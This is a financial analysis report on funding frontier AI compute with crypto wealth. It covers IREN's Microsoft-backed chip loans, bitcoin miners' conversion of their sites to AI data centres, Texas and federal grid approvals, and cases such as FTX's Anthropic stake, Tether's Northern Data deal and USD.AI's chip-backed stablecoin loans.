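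IREN was losing money when it borrowed, but Fitch gave the debt an investment-grade rating of A, the third-highest letter on its scale. Fitch could do so because repayment depends mainly on Microsoft, one of the most creditworthy companies in the world.

Lenders have a claim on everything the project company owns, including the chips and the payments from Microsoft. IREN also pledged all its shares in the project company. If the project company defaults, lenders can take it over and collect Microsoft's payments. No bitcoin secures the loan, so a fall in bitcoin's price does not directly affect it.

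Several conditions give the lenders early warning and control:

- The project company needs at least $1.05 of available cash for every $1 of debt payments, a figure lenders check every quarter. IREN may put in more money to correct a shortfall.
- Early repayment rights apply to the term loan if that ratio stays below 1.10 for six months, or if the debt exceeds 65% of the project's cost. Debt of $3.6 billion is about 62% of the chip bill.
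- The project company faces restrictions on taking on more debt, selling assets, paying money to IREN and changing its main contracts.

Microsoft's payments should cover the debt comfortably. If the prepayment reduces each year's bill equally, Microsoft still owes about $1.55 billion a year. Repaying $3.6 billion over five years at 6% takes about $850 million a year, using the same capital recovery formula as for the yearly cost of a cluster. That leaves about $700 million a year for electricity, other running costs and profit.

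IREN gives the lenders a limited guarantee. It promises that another subsidiary will manage the chips properly, and it covers part of the loss if Microsoft refuses or cancels one of the batches in which IREN delivers the service. The project company must first try to sell those chips or find another customer, and IREN pays only the remaining shortfall. For example, if Microsoft cancels a batch with $900 million of debt and the chips bring in $600 million, IREN would owe the lenders $300 million. IREN does not promise to repay the full $3.6 billion if Microsoft stops paying.

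IREN's 2026 borrowing is legally much like the NYDIG loans of 2022. In both cases a subsidiary borrowed to buy specialised machines, the machines were the collateral, and IREN kept most of its other assets out of the lender's reach. The main difference is that the revenue for repaying NYDIG depended on the price of bitcoin, whereas the revenue for repaying the 2026 lenders depends on a five-year contract with Microsoft. AI chips lose value quickly, so the lenders would struggle to recover their money if Microsoft ended the contract and demand for older chips was weak.

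Lenders had committed the money for IREN's loan by February 10, almost four months before the final agreements, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on US$3.6 Billion GPU Financing for IREN Limited* (2026). The first Microsoft building began operating between July and September, according to EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026). A regulator watching these lenders would have known about the project more than four months before any of its chips were in use.

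### A loan at 9% for weaker customers

In August 2026 IREN reported another loan, of $2.4 billion, for chips at its site in Mackenzie, British Columbia. The private credit company Blue Owl and investors advised by the bond manager PIMCO led the loan. The site's customers do not have investment-grade ratings.

| | Microsoft project | Mackenzie project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount borrowed | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
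| Interest rate | About 6% | 9% |
| Share of chip cost borrowed | About 62% | 90% |
| Customers | Microsoft | Companies without investment-grade ratings |
| Main lenders or arrangers | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and buyers of notes | Blue Owl and investors advised by PIMCO |

The extra three percentage points on $2.4 billion cost about $72 million in the first year. The rate is higher partly because the customers are weaker, but also because the lenders are covering a much larger share of the price, which would have raised the rate even with Microsoft as the customer.

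The loan and customers' prepayments together exceed the cost of the chips, and IREN can put the rest toward the building. A cluster therefore doesn't need Microsoft as a customer to attract lenders. Someone with crypto wealth could start an AI company, sell coins to pay a large deposit and let IREN borrow the rest, which might be more realistic than buying a cluster.

That customer could avoid a bank that objected to its credit rating, but private credit is still part of regulated finance. A lender that finances 90% of the chip cost would also examine where the customer's money comes from, because the lender's repayment depends on the customer.

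### Shares and convertible notes

IREN's largest source of money was the securities market. In late 2025 it raised $1 billion from new shares sold gradually on the stock exchange, $1 billion from convertible notes and $400 million from chip financing, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. It sold another $3 billion of convertible notes in May 2026, according to Davis Polk's *IREN $3 billion convertible notes offering* (2026).

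A convertible note is a bond that its owner can exchange for shares. Investors accept a low interest rate because they can profit from the exchange if the share price rises enough. IREN's May 2026 notes pay 1% a year, much less than either chip loan. But conversion would leave existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company, and IREN spent some of the money it raised on options that limit this effect.

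The project company sold its notes to a group of buyers under a private agreement. IREN sold the May 2026 convertible notes under Rule 144A, which allows sales to large institutions without registering the notes for public sale. These sales involve less public disclosure, but the money is still subject to financial regulation. The institutions that buy under Rule 144A are typically funds and insurers, and they hold the notes through brokers and custodians.

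### Each source of money by kind

| Money | Amount | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NYDIG's loans to IREN's subsidiaries, owed in September 2022 | $104 million | Crypto-native capital |
| NYDIG's loans to Core Scientific, owed in bankruptcy | $38.6 million | Crypto-native capital |
| CoreWeave's payments for converting Core Scientific's sites | Depends on each contract | Customer |
| Core Scientific's loan from Morgan Stanley | $1.125 billion | Bank |
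| Microsoft's prepayment to IREN | $1.94 billion | Customer |
| Term loan to IREN's project company | $1.5 billion | Bank |
| Notes from IREN's project company | $2.1 billion | Securities market |
| IREN's loan from Blue Owl and others | $2.4 billion | Investment funds |
| IREN's convertible notes, 2025 and May 2026 | $4 billion | Securities market |
| IREN's share sale, 2025 | $1 billion | Securities market |

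IREN's entries since 2025 add up to about $12.9 billion. Of this, 55% came from the securities market, 19% from investment funds, 15% from customers and 12% from banks. These percentages are approximate because the list leaves out some smaller deals and banks often sell parts of a loan to other lenders. None of the money on this list since 2024 came from a crypto-native lender.

A crypto-native lender could try to replace these banks and investors. For a one-gigawatt project, five times the size of Childress, with Microsoft's terms, the project company would need to borrow $18 billion, most of the roughly $23 billion that Tether had outside its reserves in 2025. The lender would also have to offer a better deal than the banks, which lend at 6%. Tether can already earn interest on US government debt, which is safer and easier to sell, so it would have little financial reason to lend at a rate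 much below 6%.

### IREN's latest accounts

In the quarter that ended in September 2026, IREN earned $200 million in revenue from AI and $28 million, or 12% of the total, from mining. Mining revenue was $67 million in the previous quarter, and it is shrinking because IREN is retiring mining machines and using their power for AI.

IREN lost $263 million in that quarter, after losing $684 million in the previous one. It had $5.8 billion of cash, some of it restricted to particular uses, and its debts exceeded its cash by $4.43 billion, according to 金融界.

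Contracts give IREN a much larger future income. They were worth about $20 billion in total at the end of September:

- Microsoft accounted for $9.6 billion, or 47%.
- Nvidia accounted for $3.4 billion, or 17%.
- AI developers and other customers accounted for $7.2 billion, or 36%.

IREN depends on its largest customer less than Core Scientific does, though Microsoft still accounts for almost half of the contracted revenue.

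IREN plans to spend another $15 billion by the end of June 2027 and has not yet found $6 billion of that. In August it had been looking for $8 billion more, according to Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q4 2026 earnings summary*. Its plans still depend on outside investors, and a delay could make those investors harder to persuade. IREN has already moved its target of $4 billion in yearly revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, citing its suppliers' schedules and a design change that a customer requested.

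### How much mining contributed

One could argue that without crypto, Microsoft and the banks would have had nothing to finance, because mining paid for the companies' early growth and gave them their sites before these loans were made.

The claim about sites is right. IREN developed the 750-megawatt Childress campus as a bitcoin mine, and Core Scientific's AI buildings use power that used to run mining machines. If a year's delay costs a one-gigawatt project more than $5 billion, a ready grid connection could be worth more than all the profit the miners have made from bitcoin.

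The argument is weaker for capital. IREN had about $485 million of mining revenue in the year to June 2025, before electricity and other costs. That would have paid for only 7% of its data centers, which were on its books at about $6.6 billion by September 2026. At the same rate, mining revenue would have taken 12 years to cover the bill for Microsoft's chips.

IREN's revenue was $240.3 million between July and September 2025, nearly all from mining. Around that time, it raised $2.4 billion, ten times as much, from shares, convertible notes and chip financing.

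IREN describes its data centers as paid for in cash, but this does not show that mining profits funded them. The company pools its cash from mining, share sales and convertible notes, and the last two brought in far more than mining. Mining revenue probably helped most by paying salaries and power bills while IREN negotiated its first AI contracts.

Even the mines were built only partly with money earned from crypto. IREN raised about $230 million when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2021, and Core Scientific went public in January 2022. Investors in registered securities markets therefore paid, while the two firms still planned to mine bitcoin, for some of the power connections that AI companies later wanted.

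Core Scientific is an even weaker example of mining as a source of capital, since it could not repay its debts from mining revenue in 2022. Its AI business began with a tenant that paid for the conversion.

A very rich crypto holder could in theory use the same sites without any lender by paying the full cost in advance. At Childress that would mean about $8.2 billion for 200 megawatts, compared with Microsoft's prepayment of $1.94 billion. But IREN is listed in the United States and normally has to report a major contract within four business days, so the customer would appear in a public filing even if no bank had reviewed the deal.

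## What surveys of mining companies and their power sites show

About a dozen listed companies, including Core Scientific and IREN, are turning bitcoin mines into AI data centers. Surveys of the group show that they have enough land and electricity for several frontier clusters but very little of the money needed to build them. Their combined bitcoin would pay for about a tenth of one cluster, so they have to borrow, and the cost of borrowing depends mostly on who the tenant is.

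### VanEck's survey of twelve companies

VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares twelve listed companies, using market data from June 4. VanEck, a US investment firm, discloses that it has exposure to bitcoin and may own shares in the companies, which is a reason to be careful with its opinions about which shares are cheap. Its figures on funding shortfalls and unfinished buildings are more credible because they make the companies look riskier.

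VanEck estimated what each site that the companies are likely to lease over the next several years would cost and earn. Where a company had not published figures, VanEck used standard ones, such as a building cost of $10 million per megawatt and yearly income of $1.5 million per megawatt after running costs. It then compared each company's cash with its spending on sites where construction should start within 12 to 18 months.

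The companies were about $50 billion short of what they needed for near-term spending, and that shortfall is more than the price of a frontier cluster. VanEck puts their long-term spending at about $221 billion but declines to call that a funding gap, because nobody knows how many of the sites will find tenants. The long-term figure is nearly four times the near-term one, so near-term spending must be somewhat above $55 billion, and the companies' cash would have covered only about a tenth of it.

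The $50 billion figure leaves out money from mining or selling bitcoin, so the true shortfall is a little smaller. Most of it is for buildings, but the totals for IREN and HIVE, a smaller miner, include chips for their AI clouds.

By June the companies had delivered about a quarter of the capacity they had leased. VanEck expects that share to fall before it rises, because large new projects will start construction in 2027 and 2028. Lenders therefore have yet to provide most of the money, and if they refused, most of the leased capacity would probably never open.

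A second survey, by Butterfill (2026) in *CoinShares 2026 Report*, has similar findings. It is independent of VanEck but not of the industry, because CoinShares runs a fund that invests in mining and power companies.

| | VanEck, June 2026 | CoinShares, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of an AI site per megawatt, without chips | $10–12 million if new, $3–4 million for some conversions | $8–15 million |
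| Progress | About 25% of leased capacity delivered | AI provides about 30% of revenue, perhaps 70% by the end of 2026 |
| Need for outside money | About $50 billion in the near term | TeraWulf owes $5.7 billion, IREN has $3.7 billion of convertible notes and Cipher has $1.7 billion of secured notes |

Butterfill counted more than $70 billion in announced AI contracts. But that revenue is spread over many years, and most of it depends on buildings the companies still have to finance.

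### How much money an existing mine saves

These building costs exclude chips. VanEck's figure for a new site is close to Epoch AI's $12 million per megawatt. With servers and networking, a complete cluster costs $36–38 million per megawatt on a new site and $29–30 million in the cheapest kind of conversion. Converting a mine therefore saves at most about a fifth of the total.

VanEck's example of a cheap conversion is the first group of leases that Riot, a US miner, signed with AMD, and it attributes the low cost to infrastructure Riot had already built. Existing infrastructure can't be the whole explanation if Butterfill is right that a mine costs only $700,000 to $1 million per megawatt to build, because Riot seems to be saving $6 million or more. Riot's buildings may be unusually good, or AMD may be accepting a simpler site or paying for some of the work.

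Conversion also destroys some of the miner's assets. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) reports that several companies are dismantling their machines and writing down their mining equipment. Core Scientific alone recorded a loss of $266.5 million.

### The cost of money with and without a strong tenant

A company's cost of capital is the average yearly return that its lenders and shareholders require. VanEck puts it in the mid-to-high teens for a miner on its own and at roughly 6–10% for a project with a financially strong tenant. Investors in such a project rely on the tenant's credit, as with IREN's loan for Microsoft's chips.

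The higher figure includes the return that shareholders want, so it is not an interest rate that a bank would quote. VanEck estimates that debt alone costs about 6% for companies whose leases have strong tenants or backstops, and more than 10% for those with short AI cloud contracts.

A miner that raised $3.65 billion, about as much as IREN borrowed for Microsoft's chips, could build a new hosting site of 304 to 365 megawatts at $10–12 million per megawatt. If each megawatt earned $1.5 million a year after running costs, the site would earn $456–548 million a year.

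| | Strong tenant, 6% | Miner alone, 16% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of $3.65 billion | $219 million | $584 million |
| Site's income minus that cost | $237–329 million | A shortfall of $36–128 million |

Whether the building makes or loses money depends on a single tenant. The miner also has to repay the $3.65 billion principal, which the table leaves out.

A rich crypto holder could ignore these rates and finance a miner that has no tenant at 6%. The holder would receive $365 million a year less than investors would normally want for that risk. Someone who cares more about having a cluster than about profit could afford this, but it would be closer to a subsidy than an investment.

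### Google's backstop for Cipher

A lease at Cipher, another US miner, shows how a tenant with a weak credit record can still get cheap financing. In September 2025 the AI cloud company Fluidstack agreed to a ten-year lease of 168 megawatts at Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas, for about $3 billion in total rent. Because lenders had little reason to trust a young company to make payments that large, Google promised to cover up to $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations if Fluidstack didn't pay. In return, Google received the right to buy about 24 million Cipher shares, or roughly 5% of the company.

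At $10 million per megawatt, 168 megawatts would cost about $1.7 billion to build. The backstop covers most of that cost but less than half of the rent, so it protects Cipher's lenders more than Cipher's profit. When Fluidstack leased another 39 megawatts in November 2025, Google raised the backstop to about $1.73 billion, which almost exactly matches Cipher's $1.7 billion of secured notes.

The project has since begun to earn money. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first rent from AI computing in the third quarter of 2026 and extended the Barber Lake lease.

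Google pays nothing unless Fluidstack fails, so a backstop lets a rich company support a large project without spending cash. A crypto holder could offer one too, but the lenders relying on it would still be banks and funds, and they would have to believe that the holder could still pay years later. They would probably want a custodian to hold the coins. If they lent against only 25% of the coins' value, a $1.4 billion promise would tie up $5.6 billion of bitcoin, or about 120,000 coins at the December 6 price of $46,506.

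### What the miners' own bitcoin would buy

No listed miner had that many coins in 2026. The companies for which VanEck gives a figure together held about 80,200 bitcoin after the first quarter. At $46,506 each, those coins would be worth $3.7 billion, enough to pay for 98 megawatts of capacity, including chips. Some companies have sold many coins since then, so the total in December was probably much lower.

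MARA, a US company that was once known for keeping every coin it mined, had the most.

| Date | Bitcoin held by MARA | Value | IT power it would buy, chips included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 30, 2025 | 52,850 | $6.0 billion | 158 MW |
| End of March 2026, at $70,000 | 35,303 | $2.5 billion | 65 MW |
| September 30, 2026, at $83,621 | 34,012 | $2.8 billion | 75 MW |
| Mid-November 2026, at the December 6 price | About 18,700 | $0.9 billion | 23 MW |

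The first row comes from MARA's *Shareholder Letter Q3 2025* (2025) and the second from VanEck. The last is an estimate that subtracts the 13,597 coins MARA said it sold after September and another 1,714 that an analyst traced on the ledger, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Tracks Additional 1,713.9 Bitcoin (BTC) Sold by MARA* (2026). It ignores newly mined coins, perhaps 1,200 over those weeks. Even if MARA had kept all 35,303 coins, they would have been worth only $1.6 billion on December 6, or about 4% of the cost of a frontier cluster.

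NewsBTC's *MARA Sells 13,597 Bitcoin for $1.1B* (2026) reports that MARA received about $1.1 billion for the coins and used $750 million to repay loans. The lenders then released 17,477 coins pledged as collateral. Those coins had been worth $1.42 billion at MARA's average selling price of $81,039, almost twice the loans. At the low of $43,137 on December 6, they would have been worth $754 million, barely more than the loans. MARA avoided a very large margin call by selling a few weeks earlier. It had been close to trouble before. Butterfill reports that the debt on one of its credit lines reached 87% of the value of the collateral when bitcoin fell to $68,000 in early 2026.

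Riot has used its own bitcoin to build AI sites more than any other miner in these surveys. According to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026), Riot sold 20,264 coins for about $1.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mainly to build data centers, and raised no money from new shares. This crypto-earned money would pay for 125–150 megawatts of new data-center buildings, not including chips. But Riot can do this only once, because it had 2,418 coins left at the end of September, about as many as it had been selling each month.

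Mining profits can't replace the coins the companies have sold. VanEck's estimates of production and energy costs for six miners imply that they would together earn about $975 million a year, before other expenses, at $70,000 per bitcoin. At $46,506, with the same production and costs, MARA, Riot and the mining business that Hut 8 controls would earn about $127 million in total, while CleanSpark, Bitdeer and HIVE would lose money on each coin. In practice, some miners would switch off their machines, which would leave more coins for the rest.

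A lower bitcoin price also makes it harder to raise money from shareholders. VanEck calculated that a fall from $70,000 to $50,000 would take about 45% off the value of MARA's shares but only 4% off Hut 8's, because Hut 8 depends more on AI leases. MARA's bitcoin holdings would lose value at the same time.

### What a miner owns at its site

Mining companies are much closer to having sites large enough for a frontier cluster than to having the cash to pay for one. In November 2026 Riot announced a 15-year lease, worth about $28 billion, for 910 megawatts of IT capacity at its Corsicana mining campus in Texas. Basis Desk's *MARA and Riot Sell Bitcoin Reserves for AI Expansion* (2026), a machine-written article, identifies the tenant as Anthropic.

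NewsBTC describes the deal as a lease of powered land. In such a lease, the landlord normally provides the land and electricity, and the tenant puts up the buildings and installs the chips. The rent is about $2.05 million per megawatt a year, more than the $1.8 million that AMD will pay Core Scientific for finished data centers. Riot may be providing more than land and electricity, or the tenant may be willing to pay a lot for power it can get soon.

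A mining site usually has four things that an AI company wants:

- Land, with enough room for new buildings.
- A substation that links the site to high-voltage lines.
- A connection agreement, in which the utility allows the site to draw power up to a stated limit.
- A power contract, which sets the price of the electricity and often pays the miner to switch off when supplies are short.

The grid connection agreement is the hardest part of a mining site to replace. In Texas, large electricity users had requested connections totaling more than 200 gigawatts by late 2025, far more than the state's grid has ever supplied at one time.

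The power contract may be less useful to an AI tenant. Riot received credits for using less power at certain times, which helped keep its average cost of mining a bitcoin to $39,265, before depreciation, in the third quarter of 2026. An AI company with $26 billion of chips has little reason to shut them down for a discount on electricity.

### Approval for an AI site in Texas

A miner in Texas needs several approvals to turn its site into an AI data center. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the rules for it.

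| What the miner has | What an AI site adds | Who has to agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | Heavier buildings, water or closed-loop cooling, fiber-optic lines | The city or county and the water supplier |
| Substation | More transformers and often a second line, in case the first fails | The transmission utility |
| Connection agreement | A higher limit, or a load that no longer switches off on request | The transmission utility and ERCOT |
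| Power contract | Supply at almost every hour of the year | The electricity supplier |
| Usually no backup power | Generators or batteries | The state environmental agency, for generators that burn fuel |

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, tightened the rules for new or expanded grid connections of 75 megawatts or more. Customers must show that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for an initial connection study, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. They must also give information about their backup generators, which ERCOT can ask them to use in an emergency. Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their power during a severe shortage.

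The law leaves many details to the commission, including the financial security that a customer must post. A miner that replaces its machines without asking for more power might avoid some of these steps, because the law refers to new and expanded connections. This would give it an advantage over a newcomer with the same amount of money. But the utility may still want to study the site, since thousands of AI chips can raise or lower their power use together within seconds.

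None of these offices regulates finance. A utility wants to know whether the customer can pay, and would normally have no reason to care whether the money came from bitcoin. A crypto-funded buyer could therefore complete the process without a bank reviewing the project. But the buyer couldn't keep the project secret, because requesting a gigawatt would reveal its location and size to a utility and a state grid operator long before the chips arrived. Texas already requires large crypto mines to register their location and ownership.

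### Federal rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees electricity transmission between states and most wholesale power sales. It has little authority over the ERCOT grid, which lies within Texas and has few links to the rest of the country, so a miner in Texas deals mostly with state bodies.

Elsewhere in the United States, state regulators and utilities have traditionally decided how a customer connects to the grid. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to set national rules for loads above 20 megawatts that connect directly to interstate transmission lines. Almost any AI data center would exceed that threshold. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., to write clearer rules for data centers that take power from an adjacent power plant.

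Mining companies that buy power plants still answer to regulators. MARA borrowed against its bitcoin to help pay for Long Ridge, a gas-fired plant in Ohio with land for a data center, but it also needed FERC's permission to buy the plant. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026), FERC approved the purchase, and the plant's permitted output should rise from 485 to 505 megawatts in the first half of 2027. That output is about half of what a frontier cluster needs for its computing equipment alone.

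### Mining sites in other countries

A buyer who wanted to avoid US regulators might look for a mine abroad. The United States, China and Russia have about 68% of the world's bitcoin mining capacity, by Butterfill's count, so most of the alternatives are small.

The network's computing power gives a rough idea of the electricity involved. VanEck's *Mid-May 2026 Bitcoin ChainCheck* (2026) put it at 964 exahashes per second, or 964 million terahashes (a terahash is a trillion guesses). If the average machine uses 20 joules per terahash, which is between the figures Butterfill gives for the newest and the middle-aged machines, then:

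964 million terahashes per second × 20 joules = 19.3 gigawatts

VanEck estimates Russia's share at 13–17%, which would be 2.5–3.3 gigawatts. In total that could run two or three frontier clusters, but the power is spread over many sites. Single projects are smaller:

| Project | Power | Compared with one gigawatt | Who supplies the power | Where the money comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
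| Bitdeer's Jigmeling site, Bhutan | 500 MW | 50% | State-owned hydropower | Bitdeer, which is listed in New York |
| HIVE's project, Paraguay | 300 MW | 30% | State utility, mainly from hydropower | HIVE, which is listed in the United States and Canada |
| BitRiver's Bratsk site, Russia | 100 MW | 10% | Siberian hydropower | Russian investors and customers |
| Bitdeer's project, Ethiopia | 40 MW | 4% | State utility, mainly from hydropower | Bitdeer |

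The comparison favors the mines because it leaves out the power needed to cool a cluster. Three of the four projects belong to companies that raise money on North American stock exchanges, so US or Canadian regulators can still reach their shareholders and lenders, even though the mines are far from the US grid.

Of all states, Bhutan comes closest to paying for computing with its own crypto. Its sovereign wealth fund used surplus hydropower to accumulate more than 13,000 bitcoin. VanEck reports that the holding has since fallen to roughly 3,121 coins and that the ledger shows no significant new mining income for over a year, though officials deny any sales. Even all 13,000 coins would be worth only about $600 million at the December 6 price, enough for 16 megawatts of AI computing. Bhutan's rivers also run low in winter, when the country imports electricity from India, so a large cluster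 there would depend on India's cooperation for part of the year.

Paraguay has plenty of hydropower from Itaipú, a dam it shares with Brazil. Its state utility sells the power and sets the price, and it raised rates for miners in 2024. Demand for mining sites there seems weak. Keel, a miner formerly called Bitfarms, agreed in early 2026 to sell a 70-megawatt mine for at most $30 million, or about $430,000 per megawatt. That is less than it costs to build a mine, and a small fraction of what AI companies will pay for power in Texas.

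**Ethiopia** has a new dam on the Blue Nile and wants foreign currency. In February 2024 its sovereign wealth fund signed a preliminary agreement with a Hong Kong company for $250 million of mining and related investment, according to VanEck. That amount would buy less than 7 megawatts of AI computing. About half of Ethiopians have no electricity, so the government would find it hard to justify supplying a gigawatt to one foreign customer. In 2025 the state utility stopped accepting new miners because it had no more power to offer.

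**Russia** has enough electricity and is already outside much of the Western financial system. But the US government bans the sale of advanced AI chips to Russia, and in 2022 it sanctioned BitRiver, one of the country's largest mining companies. Russia also restricts mining in several regions short of power, and VanEck reports that rising electricity prices are pushing some miners to leave. A buyer there might not need a Western bank but would have to use smuggled chips or much weaker ones.

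A buyer in these countries faces a different regulator, and sometimes a more powerful one. When the state owns the power company, officials can stop a project by cutting off its electricity, without going through a bank or a court. A buyer who had already spent $38 billion on the cluster would have little bargaining power.

Unreliable power also costs AI companies much more than it costs miners. An AI cluster's chips and buildings cost about 13 times as much per year as its electricity, so even free power would not make up for outages totaling more than about 28 days a year. Butterfill expects the remaining bitcoin miners to move toward cheap, intermittent electricity that AI companies can't easily use.

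Of the foreign mines in VanEck's survey, Bitdeer's Tydal site in Norway seems closest to getting a large AI tenant. In June 2026 Bitdeer was in advanced talks to lease the site, which it expects to become the country's largest AI data center. Norway has reliable hydropower but also strict financial regulation, and it follows most EU sanctions.

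## Cases where crypto money has paid for AI computing

Riot sold about $1.5 billion of bitcoin in 2026, mainly to build AI sites. FTX bought shares in an AI developer, Tether paid for chips, and people with spare stablecoins have lent them with chips as collateral. On Bittensor, a blockchain, people train AI models in exchange for newly created coins. All of these cases are small compared with the $38 billion cost of a frontier cluster.

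| Case | Amount | Form | Share of $38 billion | Independence from banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTX and Anthropic, 2021 | $500 million | Shares | 1.3% | Crypto-earned at best |
| Tether and Northern Data, 2023 | About $420 million | Chips in exchange for shares | 1.1% | Crypto-earned |
| Tether and Northern Data, 2023 | About $600 million | Unsecured loan | 1.6% | Crypto-lent |
| USD.AI, August 2026 | $265 million | Loans secured by chips | 0.7% | Crypto-lent |
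| Bittensor, one year of new coins | $237–436 million at March 2026 prices | Payment in coins | 0.6–1.1% | Crypto-settled, until contributors pay their own bills |

### FTX's shares in Anthropic

In late 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic, which then had about 40 people and had not yet released its AI model, Claude. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) reports that he invested through Alameda Research, his crypto trading firm, and that the money supported Anthropic's early research. He received about 13.5% of the company. Anthropic now takes in $500 million in under three days, based on the third-quarter revenue of $17 billion reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

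It is unclear how much of the $500 million belonged to Bankman-Fried, who, Grigera Naón writes, was illegally using FTX customers' money for other investments at the time. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, their accounts were $8 billion short. Many of them had wired their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Anthropic presumably received dollars too. Banks therefore probably handled the money both when customers deposited it and when Anthropic received it, and none of them stopped it. Regulators who rely on banks to notice crypto money going into AI also depend on them to check who owns it.

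After FTX went bankrupt, administrators took over its assets, including the Anthropic shares. Judge John Dorsey approved a sale in February 2024 to help repay creditors, according to Unchained (2024). The administrators sold 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, or $30 a share, and the other 15 million at about the same price. Alameda had paid about $11 a share.

Most of the new owners came from regulated finance. According to court documents described by The Block, the Abu Dhabi investment company ATIC agreed to buy $500 million of the shares and the trading firm Jane Street $100 million. (Grigera Naón credits Jane Street with the whole $1.34 billion, which does not fit these documents.)

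Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on November 19, 2026, after its stock market listing. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), a machine-written article, calculates that FTX's former stake would have been worth $43.3 billion, more than the price of a frontier cluster. That figure implies that each old share has since become ten. With hindsight, an early stake in an AI developer was a far better way to fund a cluster with crypto money than holding bitcoin, which is now worth about a third less than at its 2021 high. But the owner would have had to sell the shares on Nasdaq, a registered securities market, and the sale would have pushed down the price. The stake would also have shrunk to roughly 2.5% of Anthropic, too little to decide what the company builds.

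The administrators recovered the shares but not the research and computing that the $500 million had paid for. The sale came more than two years after the investment and only changed who owned part of Anthropic. A court can use such a sale to repay victims, but any training the money funded has already happened and can't be reversed.

### Tether's chips at Northern Data

In 2023 Tether spent about $420 million on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Unlock Blockchain. The chips went to Northern Data, a German-listed bitcoin miner that planned to rent them to AI startups. In return, Tether received a 20% stake in Northern Data.

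Tether then lent Northern Data €575 million (about $600 million). Northern Data said the loan would mainly help it invest in advanced hardware for AI, though TheMinerMag reports that the money was also for data centers and bitcoin mining. The loan runs until the end of 2029 and equaled about 70% of Northern Data's stock market value. It was unsecured, so Tether had no special claim on the chips if the company failed.

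IREN's lenders, by contrast, took a claim on every chip and on Microsoft's payments. Tether could accept weaker protection because it answers to only a few owners and already had a stake in the borrower. This is an advantage of crypto-native capital, since a small company could get a large loan on terms that few banks would offer.

Northern Data had about 22,400 H100 and H200 chips by late 2025, with about 2% of the computing power now at Colossus 2. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed.

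Rumble, the video platform that Tether partly owns, agreed to buy Northern Data in November 2025 and completed the purchase on June 17, 2026 (Rumble, 2026). It acquired 85.2% of the company, for about $820 million according to Simply Wall St. Rumble paid with new shares, so the deal didn't need a bank loan, but Northern Data's chips now belong to a company that trades on Nasdaq and has to file reports with US securities regulators.

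The investment looks financially disappointing so far. Northern Data's stock market value was about $857 million when it took the loan. Two years later it was $894 million, according to Bloomberg's *Tether-backed Rumble, Northern Data Said Close to Merger* (2025), even though demand for AI computing had grown greatly. Tether swapped its stake for shares in Rumble, which have also done badly.

Tether has also had to act as a customer. It promised to buy up to $150 million of chip time from the combined Rumble and Northern Data, and to spend $100 million on advertising there over two years, according to Particle.news' *Rumble to Acquire Northern Data in $767 Million All-Stock Deal*. Chowdhry's (2025) *Rumble To Buy Northern Data In Major AI Infrastructure Transaction* reports that Tether had already invested $775 million in Rumble.

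IREN had Microsoft as an outside customer, whereas Tether was Northern Data's lender, part-owner and promised customer. If Tether's profits fell, it might cut back on all three kinds of support at once.

### Stablecoin loans against AI chips

USD.AI, the lending service that received $100 million from Bullish, gathers stablecoins from many people and lends them to companies that own AI chips. Based on the description by 3DTested and USD.AI's usual terms, a loan works like this:

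1. A depositor hands over a stablecoin such as USDC and receives USDai, a token that is meant to stay worth one dollar. Depositors who want interest lock up their USDai in exchange for a second token.
2. The borrower's chips go into an insured data center, which keeps physical custody of them. Legal documents record the lenders' claim on the chips, and USD.AI creates a blockchain token that stands for each one.
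3. USD.AI lends stablecoins against those tokens. The borrower normally converts them into bank dollars.
4. AI developers rent the chips. The borrower repays the loan from the rent, and depositors receive the interest.
5. If the borrower stops paying, the lenders can claim the chips. They can't pursue the borrower's other assets, because the loans are non-recourse.

The blockchain token makes the claim easy to transfer but doesn't help the lenders physically recover the chips. If the data center refused to hand them over, the lenders would have to go to court like any other creditor.

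*Crucible Capital Draws $26.8M Loan from USD.AI* (2026) reports that Crucible Capital, an investment firm, borrowed $26.8 million in April 2026 against 576 Nvidia B300 chips in Washington State, or about $46,600 per chip. It was USD.AI's largest loan up to then.

On August 28, 2026, USD.AI had $265 million in loans and $491.1 million in total deposits, according to The Defiant. The loan figure includes money set aside for borrowers but not yet paid out, and $98.1 million of it is for one data center company, Duos Edge AI. The full $265 million would pay for 7 megawatts of AI computing. Ordinary lenders were already making much larger loans in August 2023, when a group led by the investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone lent CoreWeave $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*. That loan was almost nine times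 USD.AI's total lending three years later.

USD.AI's loans totaled just over $100 million at the end of April 2026 and grew more than two and a half times over the next four months. If that growth rate continued, they would be enough to cover the $26 billion of servers and networking for a one-gigawatt cluster in about a year and a half.

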